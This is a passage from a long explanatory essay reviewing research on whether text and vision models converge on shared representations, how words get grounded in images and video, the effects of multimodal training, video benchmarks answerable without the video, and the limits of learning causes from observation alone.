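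| Teapot | 3 | 1 | vase, cup | cup, vase | 2 |
| Cat | 9 | 9 | dog, teapot | dog, vase | 1 |
| Dog | 10 | 10 | cat, teapot | cat, vase | 1 |

With $k=2$, the lists share 8 of 10 entries, so $A = 0.8$. With $k=1$, only the cat and the dog have the same nearest neighbour in both models, so $A$ drops to 0.4. Both models separate crockery from pets, but they place different pieces of crockery closest to the cup. Random lists would score 0.5 on average with $k=2$ and 0.25 with $k=1$. With $k=4$, any two models would score 1, because each list would contain every other item.

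Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and set $k$ to 10. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it agreed with the vision models. The highest score was only about 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.01 by chance. The researchers left open whether the remaining gap from full agreement was noise or a real difference. CLIP agreed with the language models more than the vision-only networks did, as expected, since it had learned from captions.

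### What happens with millions of items

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept the same 1,024 items as starting points but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. Agreement between DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA at $k=10$ fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. At $k=1$, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Agreement declined similarly between a language model and a video encoder, and between a language model and an audio encoder, on sets of up to 100,000 items.

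The test becomes stricter as the set grows because $k$ stays the same. Ten neighbours are about 1% of a set of 1,024, but one in 1.5 million of a set of 15 million. A small set might contain just a few cars, so both models list them as neighbours of any car. In a large set, the vision model can find cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds captions that name the same make. The lists no longer overlap, though both are reasonable. When Koepke and colleagues increased $k$ with the size of the set, so that it always covered the closest 1%, agreement stayed steady.

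A defender of the hypothesis can therefore say that the agreement never went away and that the researchers changed the question. Compared with chance, the agreement increased. A score of 0.135 with 1,024 items is about 14 times what random lists would give, and a score of 0.008 with 15 million items is about 12,000 times. Koepke and colleagues give the second ratio as about 800, which would fit a set of 1 million, but either ratio rules out coincidence.

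They reply that identical representations would score 1 however large the set was. They also compared pairs of vision models and pairs of language models on the larger sets, and these pairs still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. So models of the same kind largely agree on fine structure that text and vision models arrange differently. This seems a good answer to the claim that the models are converging on one representation, but not to the weaker claim that they share broad categories.

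The defender could also argue that the captions leave out too much. Two vision models receive the same pixels, but a caption such as "a red car" doesn't mention the camera angle. Huh and colleagues had found that more detailed captions improved agreement between text and vision models. Koepke and colleagues tested this on ImageNet pictures, with captions of up to 500 words written by Google's Gemini. Longer captions improved agreement at first, but the gains stopped somewhere between 100 and 250 words, with agreement still well below that between two vision models. Even 500 words leave out a lot, so this result doesn't fully rule out missing information as the cause.

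### How much the models share

Koepke and colleagues also compared models on the ImageNet pictures using measures that cover more than the nearest neighbours. One ranks all pairs of pictures by similarity and correlates the two models' rankings. By this measure, agreement between text and vision models was only 51–58% of the agreement between vision models. By a second measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), which gives most weight to the broadest differences between items, it was 83–92%. The correlation was 0.75 when the researchers kept only the three most important dimensions of each model's vectors, and 0.55 when they used all the dimensions. The models' representations apparently match on a few large divisions and much less on everything else.

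One result fits less well with the view that text and vision models agree on broad categories but not on fine structure. Among pictures from a single ImageNet category, agreement between text and vision models was 77–85% of the level between vision models. For the averages of whole categories, it was 0.79, against 0.94 for the least similar vision models, or about 84%. If the two kinds of model disagreed mainly about fine detail, the first percentage should be clearly lower than the second. The neighbour counts are therefore stronger evidence for that view than these figures.

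The trend with stronger language models has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including recent ones, on the original 1,024 items. They fitted a line to the older models' results on four tests of reasoning and knowledge, then checked whether it predicted how well newer models agreed with DINOv2. The line did worse than guessing the newer models' average, because agreement had levelled off. On two measures closer to ordinary text prediction, part of the trend continued. Recent progress in reasoning may have little to do with how models arrange pictures of everyday things. If so, a more capable model still isn't always closer to a shared model of reality.

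The natural abstraction hypothesis, set out by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth in 2021, gives one reason why broad categories might match. He argued that most details of a physical system don't affect anything far away from it, so a much shorter summary is enough for most predictions. In LeCun's example of a gas, temperature and pressure cover nearly everything that matters outside the container. If the world determines which summaries are useful, then people, text-only models and vision-only models should all arrive at similar ones, and these would be natural concepts. The hypothesis is consistent with both the agreement on broad categories and the disagreement about close neighbours, since it doesn't imply that everyone must keep the same details. It gives less reason to expect agreement on concepts that depend on human purposes, such as cups, unless the model's data include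 people using them.

### Correcting for chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger models can also seem to agree more for purely statistical reasons. Measures such as CKA give a positive score even to random vectors. The score rises as the vectors have more dimensions relative to the number of items, and larger models usually have vectors with more dimensions. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. This gives 144 chances of a lucky match between two 12-layer models and 1,600 between two 40-layer models.

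Their remedy is to shuffle the pairs, so that the caption for a cup might go with a photograph of a dog, and repeat the whole analysis many times. They take the score $\tau$ that only about 5% of the shuffled results exceed, and rescale the real score $s$:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

With a raw score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.25, for instance, the corrected score is 0.20.

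They applied this correction to 204 pairings of vision and language models on the original 1,024 items. The correlation between the CKA score and the language model's strength fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour agreement stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models are converging on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between items or their overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

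This is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' finding that agreement on close neighbours disappeared, because the two groups mean different things by "close". Gröger and colleagues used ten neighbours out of 1,024, the closest 1%, and agreement at that level also survived in the larger sets. Their correction makes it very unlikely that this agreement is a statistical accident, but it doesn't show that the agreement extends to finer distinctions.

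### Video and the order of events

Most of this evidence comes from still images. In *Dynamic Reflections*, Zhu, Han and colleagues (2025) compared language models with 85 vision models and variants, using 1,024 ten-second videos that ten people had each described in a sentence. With one frame and one caption, agreement was about as low as in the original study. It rose to nearly 0.4 in some cases when the models received more frames and all ten captions. For DINOv2, they summarised the effect of the number of frames $n_f$ and captions $n_c$ as

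$$A \approx 0.37 - 0.05\,n_f^{-1.76} - 0.13\,n_c^{-1.4}$$

This gives 0.19 for one frame and one caption, and 0.36 for eight frames and ten captions. So a good part of the original gap came from giving the models too few frames and captions. But the formula levels off at 0.37, and the equivalent limit for VideoMAEv2, a vision-only video model, is about 0.41. With the same models, more frames and captions wouldn't bring either score close to 1.

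VideoMAEv2 had the highest agreement with text in the comparison that used one caption per video, but a version of this model did not do much better than chance on the IntPhys tests. A model can group videos much as captions do without being good at predicting what objects will do.

Agreement also depended more on what was in a video than on the order of events. Zhu and colleagues used simple clips in which one coloured circle appears before or after another. In the language models, the vector for a caption such as "a red circle appears after a blue circle" tended to be closest to the vector for the same sentence with the colours swapped, which reverses the order. A sentence with the same meaning, "a blue circle appears before a red circle", was no closer to the caption than one that gave the wrong order. The researchers used vectors from fairly early layers, so later layers may separate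 these sentences better. When they replaced the captions of real videos with ones that put the events in the wrong order, agreement fell only slightly.

### Pairing words with pictures by structure alone

All these studies use pictures and captions that people have already paired. A harder test is to hide the pairing and try to recover it from the relations within each model. If the vision model puts cats near dogs and far from aeroplanes, and the language model does the same with the words, those relations might be enough to match the words to the pictures.

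Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried this with collections of labelled photographs. They averaged a vision model's vectors for all the pictures in a category, and a language model's vectors for several phrases naming it. This gave one table of similarities between groups of pictures, $X$, and another between words, $Y$. They then searched for the matching $\pi$ that made the two tables differ least:

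$$\pi^* = \arg\min_\pi \sum_{i,j} \ell\big(X_{ij},\, Y_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}\big)$$

where $\ell$ measures the difference between two entries. Ten categories allow 3,628,800 possible matchings, few enough for a computer to check them all.

The best matchings were often right. With DINOv2, which learned without captions, accuracy reached 80% on one set of ten categories and 100% on another, compared with 10% for random matching. In another experiment, an algorithm sorted the pictures into ten groups without using the labels, and the researchers matched those groups to words. This named up to 51.1% of the pictures correctly, which is low for a classifier, but the system had not been told what any picture showed.

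The results for larger sets are less impressive than they look. Schnaus and colleagues couldn't expect an arbitrary set of categories to match, so they used the true pairing to search for sets in which the two models' similarities already agreed. For some of these sets, matching was accurate with up to about 40 categories, but accuracy fell as the sets grew, and CLIP usually did better than DINOv2. This shows that sets that can be matched exist, but not that someone could find them without knowing the pairing. The search also becomes very slow at around 100 categories, whereas a language has tens of thousands of words, many of them for things no photograph shows. Even a perfect search couldn't choose between two words if swapping them left all the similarities unchanged.

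Blind matching doesn't refute the permutation argument, in which "bear" and "cup" swap referents without changing the text. That argument is about what text alone can determine, while blind matching adds a second structure, learned from pictures. This is more like deciphering an ancient script with the help of a known language. The result is still striking because it shows that text contains enough structure to identify the right pictures, at least for a few broad categories. But a separate program did the matching. The language model never received the pictures, and the matching didn't change it.

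### From descriptions to video frames

If text and vision models shared enough structure, a skill learned from text might carry over to video. Mishra, Sternig and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding in the Dark*, tested this with Qwen3-8B, a text-only language model. They trained it on 134,000 invented sequences of up to 100 descriptions, each like a film described frame by frame. Given a question about an event, the model had to say where the event began and ended. LLM2CLIP, an encoder trained on images and their captions, turned each description into a vector for the language model. At test time, the researchers replaced the descriptions with real video, which the visual half of the same encoder turned into vectors.

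Each answer's score was the overlap between the predicted and true intervals as a percentage of the total time the two covered. If an event lasts from second 10 to second 20 and the model answers 15 to 25, the overlap is 5 seconds out of 15, for a score of 33. The language model averaged 61.54 on written sequences. On raw video, it averaged 4.99 on the Charades-STA benchmark and 11.12 on QV-Highlights.

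The researchers then added a step that replaced the visual vectors with text vectors before they reached the language model. For each frame, the system found the closest entries in a list of 200,000 encoded words and phrases, such as "woman" or "sitting", and passed on the average of their vectors. Scores rose to 14.45 and 20.72 without further training, but the best system they cite for Charades-STA scored 36.80 after training on paired video and text.

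Part of the drop from text to video probably has nothing to do with vision, because the written sequences were artificial and real videos may be harder. But the correction helped on the same videos, so the form of the visual vectors must account for some of the drop. Caption matching doesn't require a picture and its caption to have the same vector, and in practice picture vectors and caption vectors tend to occupy different regions. Removing the average difference between them didn't solve the problem, so the mismatch is more complicated than a constant shift.

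These results don't directly contradict the Platonic hypothesis, which concerns relations among vectors rather than the vectors themselves. Huh and colleagues say that a model trained on one kind of data needn't be able to process another immediately. They did expect a simple function to translate between aligned representations, and this experiment gives that expectation little support. The encoder had already learned from image–caption pairs, which should have made the transfer easier. With separately trained encoders, Mishra and colleagues would have had no ready-made way to find the words closest to a frame.

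### Whether agreement is evidence of reference

Huh and colleagues suggest that convergence would give language models "some notion of grounding in the visual domain" even without pictures. This is plausible if grounding means having the right relations among concepts. It doesn't follow for referential grounding, because every measure of agreement compares one set of relations with another. If we reinterpreted the bear as the cup and the cup as the bear in both models, all the scores would stay the same. So even perfect agreement, which would mean the models had the same conceptual roles, wouldn't settle what either model's states were about.

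*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly objects that convergence can't determine what a representation is about without some further criterion, which might come from the tasks the representation serves. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models trained on different kinds of data share semantic structure, but rejects the Platonic account of it. It argues that the underlying reality Huh's group describes isn't a representation, so representations can't converge to it. Huh's group could answer that models converge on a representation of that reality's statistics, which is what their proof describes. That would meet the objection, but it wouldn't explain why a representation of those statistics is about cups.

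Agreement is more useful as evidence about causes. When two models trained on separate data arrange things alike, something probably influenced both, and the obvious candidate is the world. Such an influence would support the claim that a text-only model's states carry information about real cups, which is the causal condition in Coelho Mollo and Millière's account. But people also influenced both sets of data, since they chose what to photograph and what to write about, and often put the picture and the words on the same web page. Koepke and colleagues think overlapping internet data would be enough to produce broad agreement. Footage from a fixed camera not aimed at anything in particular would be a better test, because it would remove much of this human selection.

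Disagreement doesn't rule out reference either. A potter might sort cups by their glaze and a café owner by how much they hold. They would disagree about which cups are most alike, but they would still be talking about the same cups.

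## What happens when text and video are combined

Training one network on both text and visual data should improve it if each kind of data supplies something the other lacks, but would bring little benefit if text-only and vision-only models learn much the same things. Testing this requires changing one kind of data while keeping the rest fixed. Most multimodal systems are unsuitable for this test because their developers start from a finished language model and add images later, which makes it hard to tell what the system learned from which data.

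### Adding video to text

Tong and colleagues avoided this problem by training every network from scratch. The text-only baseline received 520 billion tokens of web text. Other networks received the same amount of text plus about 520 billion tokens of visual data, such as uncaptioned video or captioned images. At 256 tokens per frame and one frame per second, that much video would last more than half a million hours.

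Tong and colleagues measured text prediction by perplexity, the exponential of the average next-token loss. A network with a perplexity of 13 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens. The network trained on text and raw video did slightly better than the baseline on web text similar to its training data, and slightly worse on a less familiar collection of notes. The Decoder's *LLM text data is drying up, but Meta points to unlabeled video* reported that raw video doesn't hurt language abilities at all, which fits the result on web text but not the one on notes. Captioned images harmed text prediction more than raw video did. The researchers blame the captions, which don't read like ordinary web text, and found that captions less like web text did more damage.

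Adding an enormous amount of video barely changed how well the network predicted text. Perhaps text already contains most of what a network needs to know about the world to predict more text. But the network's design may also have kept it from learning much about words from video. Each layer had separate weights for text and visual tokens, and the two kinds of token shared only the attention step, where tokens exchange information. Tong and colleagues chose this design because sharing more of the weights made text prediction worse. Perplexity is also an insensitive measure of physical knowledge, since few tokens on the web depend on knowing, for example, how a cup falls.

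### Adding text to pictures

Text seemed to help with images more than images helped with text. In a smaller experiment, Tong and colleagues combined up to 100 billion tokens of text with up to 100 billion tokens of captioned images. For any given amount of image data, adding text improved the pictures the network generated. But one of the two measures, GenEval, checks whether a picture matches a written prompt, and Tong and colleagues suggest that the network may have improved because it understood prompts better. Training on more text should help a network handle a prompt like "a red cup to the left of a plate", even if the text taught it nothing about how cups look. The experiment didn't include raw video, so it can't show whether text helps a network predict what will happen next in a clip.

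Models needed captioned images to answer questions about pictures and to generate pictures from prompts. This is what one would expect from Bender and Koller's thought experiment about unpaired photographs, since nothing in the text-and-video training data connected the word "cup" to the cups in the videos.

Training on video without matching text may make it easier for a model to learn later how words connect to what they describe. Tong and colleagues trained one network on 100 billion tokens of questions and answers about images. They trained others on 20 billion tokens of these plus 80 billion tokens of raw video, captioned images or plain text. All of the mixed networks did better than the first. The gain from raw video suggests that training on video prepares a network to learn from captions and answers. But plain text helped too, so some of the benefit may come from more varied data.

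Raw video was most useful for predicting what a moving robot's camera would record next. When the researchers added 50 billion tokens of raw video to 50 billion tokens of robot navigation data, errors fell more than when they added the same amount of text, captioned images, or further navigation data. This is roughly what LeCun would expect, since the task depends on how scenes change and hardly at all on what people call things.

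### Why vision needs more data

Developers with more computing power can use it to train a larger network, to train on more data, or to do some of both. Tong and colleagues estimated the best split by training networks of different sizes with several fixed amounts of computation. If $C$ is the amount of computation, the best number of parameters $N$ and the best number of training tokens $D$ grow roughly as

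$$N \propto C^{a}, \qquad D \propto C^{b}, \qquad a+b=1$$

For language, $a$ was about 0.47 and $b$ about 0.53, so the network and its data should grow at similar rates. For vision, the figures were 0.37 and 0.63. The table applies these figures to a developer with 100 times as much computing power.

| | Best increase in network size | Best increase in training data |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 8.7 times | 11.5 times |
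| Vision | 5.5 times | 18.2 times |

A combined network has only one size, so the two requirements conflict. Tong and colleagues estimate that when a network grows from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, the best amount of visual data grows 14 times as much as the best amount of text. For growth to a trillion parameters, the factor is 51. The conflict is smaller in a mixture-of-experts network, which contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. In these networks, $b$ was 0.59 for language and 0.64 for vision.

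These figures describe how the need for data grows, not how much video a network needs to learn what a cup is. The researchers measured vision by how well the network predicted held-out images with captions, which rewards predicting many details unrelated to concepts. Still, the result is consistent with Levine's point that visual recordings contain little information for their size. If each extra image token mostly repeats what the network has already learned, it will need many of them.

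### Adding video to a finished language model

Hwang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video*, started from a finished language model, Qwen3-1.7B, but made the comparison fair by adding only one thing. They trained one copy on 7 million video clips without captions or any other text. Each clip had 16 frames, taken five seconds apart. A vision encoder turned the frames into 64.4 billion visual tokens, and the language model learned to predict each token's vector $v_{i+1}$ from the ones before it. The loss for each prediction $\hat{v}_{i+1}$ was

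$$1 - \frac{\hat{v}_{i+1}\cdot v_{i+1}}{\lVert \hat{v}_{i+1}\rVert\,\lVert v_{i+1}\rVert}$$

which is zero when the two vectors point the same way. This copy and another that had skipped the video then received identical training on 3.9 million images with instructions and answers. Two further copies trained on captions that another model had written for the video frames. One learned to predict the caption of the current frame, and the other the caption of the next.

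| Average score | Original Qwen3-1.7B | No video | Raw video | Captions of the next frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 video tests | – | 49.67 | 52.59 | 52.51 |
| 10 image tests | – | 48.72 | 53.80 | 53.54 |
| 14 text tests | 51.38 | 48.03 | 48.89 | 47.40 |

The copy of the model trained on video scored higher than the other copy, by 2.9 points on video tests, 5.1 on image tests and 0.9 on text tests. But the original model did better on text than either copy, so the video training didn't improve its language, though it may have reduced the damage from the image training that followed. Even this is uncertain, because two of the 14 text tests, school mathematics and multi-step reasoning, account for most of the 0.9 points. On the reasoning test, two rounds of image training from the same starting point gave results 11.7 points apart, more than twice the video-trained copy's advantage.

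The gains on images and video look more solid, though they may have little to do with movement. Scores rose most on questions about charts, by 8.2 points, and by only 1.5 points on TempCompass, which tests detailed reasoning about time. Nearly all the improvement came in the first 30% of the video training. If the model had been building up knowledge of how objects behave, the scores would probably have kept rising for longer. An early jump followed by a plateau looks more like a language model adapting to visual tokens. Hwang and colleagues say that shuffling the frames would help settle the question. If shuffled video worked as well, the order of events wouldn't explain the gains.

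### Language hidden in the encoder

Language influenced how both studies represented video, because the encoders that turned frames into vectors had learned from captions. Hwang and colleagues used SigLIP, and Tong and colleagues used SigLIP 2 by default. Hwang and colleagues also trained their language model to predict SigLIP's vectors, which captions had helped to shape, though the model never received a caption itself.

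This weakens their conclusion that raw video works as well as captions. The captions may have added nothing because SigLIP had already supplied much of the same information. Repeating the experiment with DINOv2 or V-JEPA 2 as the encoder would show how much SigLIP contributed. It could be quite a lot, since Wang and colleagues' video model became noticeably worse at recognising human activities when they replaced SigLIP with DINOv2.

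Tong and colleagues' finding about text is more reliable because they tested several encoders and raw pixels. Text prediction stayed close to the text-only baseline each time, and raw pixels gave the best result by a small margin. On questions about images, training on both kinds of data beat training on text alone with various encoders, although SigLIP 2 scored higher than the encoders that compress images to rebuild them.

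### Learning words from pictures

Tong and colleagues' networks received far more text than anyone could read, which may have left little for pictures to add. In *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes*, Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2023) trained small language models on much less text, between 4,300 and 2.1 million image captions, with or without the images. The image encoder had learned from unlabelled pictures, so the captions were the only language used in training.

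Adding pictures helped when there was little text and the researchers split each caption into single words, pairing each word with the image. Models trained this way were better than models trained on the captions alone at judging which words were related and at predicting features such as whether a thing is edible. They were worse at telling synonyms from opposites and nouns from verbs. With 2.1 million captions, the text-only models did as well or better even on the tasks where pictures had helped. The comparison favours the text-only models in one respect, because captions describe what is in a picture far more often than ordinary conversation does.

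Giving a model both the picture and the whole caption did not combine their advantages. One type of model learned almost the same relations among words as a text-only model, apparently because nearby words were easier to learn from than the image. Another type did worse with whole captions than with single words. Zhuang and colleagues also tested whether models preferred a sensible sentence such as "Wear your shoes" to an odd one such as "Eat your shoes". The models given images did no better than the text-only ones, and most did worse.

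The models trained on pictures and single words were closest to people on concrete nouns. They did badly on verbs, perhaps because a still photograph shows little of an action. They also differed from people on colours. People treat "red" and "blue" as related because both are colours, whereas a model trained on pictures may represent them mainly as looking different. So part of the human concept of colour comes from how people classify things in language, even though colour is where seeing ought to help most.

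Others have found it just as hard to combine the two. BabyLM is a competition to train language models on no more than 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear while growing up. In 2024, its organisers added a track with images, and no entry in that track beat the organisers' baseline models. This may be due more to current methods than to images, since children learn from both.

### One child's video and speech

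In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues tested whether a network could learn words from what one child saw and heard. They trained it on 61 hours of video from a camera worn on the child's head, along with transcripts of what people said to him. One part of the network, already trained on the child's video without any words, turned each frame into a vector. A second part turned each utterance into a vector, and training brought the vectors for a frame and an utterance from the same moment closer together. Given a word and four pictures from the child's video, the network chose the right picture about 62% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. On photographs of objects against a white background, it scored about 35%.

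Vong and Lake (2026), in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, repeated the work with all three children in the SAYCam collection. Speech-recognition software transcribed 266,000 utterances from about 500 hours of video. Networks trained on each child's recordings learned to match words with pictures, and to some extent they could also do this with the other children's videos and with ordinary photographs. Results depended more on which child's recordings a network was trained on than on the network's design. Parents differ in how often they talk about what their child is looking at.

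The network attaches words to things it can already tell apart by sight, much as Harnad proposed. Vong and Lake showed that this is possible for common nouns with roughly the data one child receives. They tested mostly concrete nouns, so their study provides little evidence about words like "promise".

It also bears on Bender and Koller's claim that children need to share attention with another person to learn a language. The network shared attention with nobody, but the parents in the recordings were talking to a child about things in front of him, so their shared attention had already helped match the words to the pictures. The same network might learn much less from 61 hours of television.

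### How a network uses a picture to choose a word

V-JEPA 2 is a larger example of connecting a language model to a model that learned from video alone. Developers usually connect language models to encoders trained with captions, and many assumed that this was necessary for good results. Assran and colleagues used an encoder trained without language and reported the best results at the time on several sets of questions about videos. V-JEPA 2's states must therefore contain information that a language model can learn to put into words, even if the human categories came from the language model.

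Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, examined how such a link forms inside a network. They began with transcripts of parents talking to children, which include notes about what is happening in the room. Each word received two unrelated token numbers, one for the notes and one for speech. Nothing told the network that "book" in a note and "book" in a sentence had anything to do with each other. After a note that a child had asked for a new book, the researchers measured how strongly the network expected "book" to follow "I love this". They compared this with the same sentence after a note about something else, such as a toy:

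$$G = \log\frac{P(\text{spoken “book”}\mid\text{note mentions a book})}{P(\text{spoken “book”}\mid\text{note mentions a toy})}$$

Averaged over 100 nouns, $G$ rose during training. At first it was highest for words whose two forms often appeared near each other in the data. Later that relationship weakened while $G$ kept rising, so the network hadn't merely memorised which tokens tend to occur together. This pattern appeared in transformers and in Mamba-2, a newer type of network, but hardly at all in the LSTM, an older type that has to compress everything it has read into a single running summary.

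In a 12-layer transformer, a few attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, carried information from the note to the point where the network chose the next word. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. When Wu and colleagues switched off about seven of these heads, the probability the network gave to the right word fell by roughly half. Switching off the same number of other heads made almost no difference.

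Up to this point, the experiment had involved only text, because people had written the notes. Wu and colleagues accept that it can be read as a study of how a network connects symbols to one another. They then replaced the notes with photographs, which DINOv2 had turned into vectors without using captions. For the comparison, an image generator painted over the relevant object. The effect was similar but smaller, and switching off the heads that carried information from the object to the word again made the right word less likely.

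So the network uses what is in the picture to choose a word, which a probe couldn't have shown. The result also comes close to meeting Cojocariu's test of causal coupling, since removing the horse from the picture changes what the network predicts will come next. But this experiment covers only words for things in the current picture, and a network might use the same word quite differently when there is no picture. Pairing words with pictures also answers only part of the permutation argument. It ties "cup" to images of cups, so nobody can swap what "cup" and "bear" refer to without also reinterpreting the images. But it doesn't explain what makes an image about a cup, for which causation seems the best explanation.

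### Video questions that don't need the video

Most of the video scores above come from multiple-choice questions, and a model with enough general knowledge can answer many of these without the video. *Watch Before You Answer* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by giving leading models only the questions and answer choices from three common benchmarks. The table shows the percentage each model got right.

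| Question and options only | VideoMME | VideoMMMU | MMVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.0 | 9.8 | 19.8 |
| GPT-4o | 47.0 | 38.6 | 46.6 |
| GPT-5 | 48.2 | 41.0 | 57.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.3 | 52.7 | 61.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.2 | 61.1 | 63.4 |

The strongest models got over half the questions right on all three benchmarks, but some of those answers were lucky guesses. If a model answers a share $k$ of the questions correctly without guessing, and its guesses on the rest have a chance $g$ of being right, its score is $k + (1-k)g$. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, $k$ is about 44% on VideoMME, 57% on VideoMMMU and 54% on MMVU. For GPT-4o, it is around 30% on each.

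Zhang and colleagues describe four ways to answer without watching:

- The wording may give the answer away. Asked how a cookie changes after somebody decorates it, a model can pick "It becomes more colorful".
- General knowledge may be enough. Someone climbing down a cliff probably relies on a rope.
- The other options may be absurd. People pour cooking oil into a wok, not onto the floor.
- A model can imagine a typical scene and be right. A cat in a video may well be grooming itself.

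To prevent this, VideoMME excluded questions that a leading model of the time could answer without the video. Newer models know more, so questions that used to require the video no longer do. Zhang and colleagues found that newer models tended to score higher without the video, while the extra points from having it often stayed flat or fell. A higher score on these tests can therefore come from better knowledge of the world rather than better use of video. The results also show how predictable everyday events are to a model that knows what people usually do, although these models trained on images as well as text, so the results can't be credited to text alone.

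This problem affects how to read the earlier results. After training on raw video, Hwang and colleagues' small model scored 45.15 on VideoMME when shown the videos, while GPT-4o scored 47.0 without them. The small model's 2.3-point gain over the copy not trained on raw video could still be real, because both copies started with the same general knowledge. But Hwang and colleagues didn't report what either copy scored without the test videos, so neither the score nor the gain shows how much watching them helped the model. V-JEPA 2's score of 84.0 on PerceptionTest also needs to be compared with its score without the videos, since its attached language model could have guessed some of the answers.

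Shortcuts may also affect what models learn. Zhang and colleagues removed the questions that GPT-5 mini could answer from the text alone, 31% of the total, from a popular set of 263,000 training questions about videos and images. They then trained copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts video, on the full set and on the reduced one. With 64 frames per video, the original model averaged 57.2 on the three benchmarks. Training on the full set lowered this to 53.3, and training on the reduced set raised it to 59.5. On questions that GPT-5 mini couldn't answer without the video, the model trained on the reduced set scored 47.9, compared with 42.9 for the one trained on the full set. Some of that benefit may come from removing easy questions, because a question that GPT-5 mini gets wrong without the video might be hard for other reasons.

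## Whether watching is enough without acting

A model trained on recordings or text learns from events it didn't take part in. It can't push a cup to see whether it tips. Spiegel thinks this keeps such models from forming good concepts, and LeCun wants world models that predict the results of actions. The mathematics of causation gives a more precise reason to doubt that watching is enough, and that reason applies to people as well as networks.

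### Two stories about a cat

Suppose a silent camera films a shelf that holds a cat and a cup, and 100 clips show the following:

| | Cup falls | Cup stays |
|---|---|---|
| Cat jumps | 45 | 5 |
| Cat sits still | 5 | 45 |

In the cat story, the cat jumps in half the clips for reasons of its own. A jump shakes the shelf, so the cup falls 90% of the time when the cat jumps and 10% when it doesn't. In the train story, the cat's jump has no effect on the cup. An underground train passes in half the clips, always startles the cat into jumping, and a moment later shakes the cup off the shelf 90% of the time. When there's no train, the cat sits still and the cup falls 10% of the time. Both stories produce the same table, with events in the same order, so a model that uses the cat's jump to predict whether the cup will fall does equally well whichever story is true.

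The stories differ once somebody holds the cat still. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, define an intervention as fixing some variables at chosen values while every other mechanism stays as it was. With "do" marking an intervention, the chance that the cup falls is

$$P(\text{falls}\mid do(\text{still})) = 0.1 \quad\text{(cat story)}$$

$$P(\text{falls}\mid do(\text{still})) = 0.5\times 0.9 + 0.5\times 0.1 = 0.5 \quad\text{(train story)}$$

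because holding the cat doesn't stop the trains. Merely seeing a still cat gives 0.1 in both stories, since in the train story a still cat is a sign that no train is passing.

In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2021), Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues prove that for almost all causal systems, observations alone don't settle what interventions would do, however many observations there are. Ibeling and Icard add that without assumptions, observations never settle the results of every possible intervention, though they may settle some. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist behind this framework, gives an example in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). A shop can't learn from its sales data alone what would happen if it doubled a price, because customers would react to the change.

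*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of systems in which the missing information grows with the square of the system's size, even for a learner with unlimited observations.

A researcher can often calculate the effect of an intervention from recordings if she already knows which variables can affect which, and the recordings include the right ones. Suppose a hanging lamp in the film swings whenever a train passes, and the cat sometimes sleeps through a train. Among the clips in which the lamp swings, she could compare those where the cat jumps with those where it sleeps. She can also identify the whole causal structure from observations if no hidden factor affects two variables at once, every effect is proportional to its cause, and the random variation doesn't follow a bell curve. But she can't determine from the original recordings whether there is a hidden factor, such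 as the train.

Like the permutation argument, the theorem is about what can be determined from the data alone. A network might still favour the correct story because of its design or what it learned elsewhere. If it preferred simple explanations, it would choose the cat story, which needs no invisible trains, and it would be wrong if there were trains.

### Actions without labels, and causes in words

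Video and text both contain more than observations in this sense. Film often shows people intervening, for instance by lifting the cat off the shelf. If the cup then falls as often as before, that is evidence that the cat isn't causing the falls. But the film doesn't mark the lift as an intervention or record why it happened. If the owner moves the cat only when she feels a train coming, the cup will fall especially often afterward, and lifting the cat will appear to cause the falls.

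A video model can learn a lot about what people tend to do. Assran and colleagues trained a probe on V-JEPA 2's states to predict what somebody in a kitchen would do one second later, choosing among 3,568 possible actions. The correct action was among its five best guesses 39.7% of the time, averaged over types of action, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system. But the probe only predicts what people would have done anyway, which is still observation rather than action.

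Text can report the result of an intervention. "We shut the cat in the kitchen for a week and the cup still fell whenever a train went by" settles a question about cause that 100 silent clips couldn't. Text also includes laboratory reports, accounts of fixing software, and explanations of why something broke. Many of these explanations are wrong, and a text-only model can't repeat the experiment to check. Still, LeCun's comparison of bytes leaves out this advantage of text.

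### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

A learner that can't discover every cause from records might still learn from them how to investigate. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, using a small artificial world of five variables whose causal links changed in every episode. An expert program first altered each variable to see what happened, then used the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible. A network learned only by imitating recordings of the expert.

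In the training episodes, variable D never affected variable E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the network act for itself in episodes where D was the main influence on E. It ran the experiments, found the new link and used it to earn close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than simple rules based on correlations did. It had to intervene during the test because observing alone wasn't enough. In a version with ten variables, it also experimented correctly on sets of variables it had never seen the expert test together.

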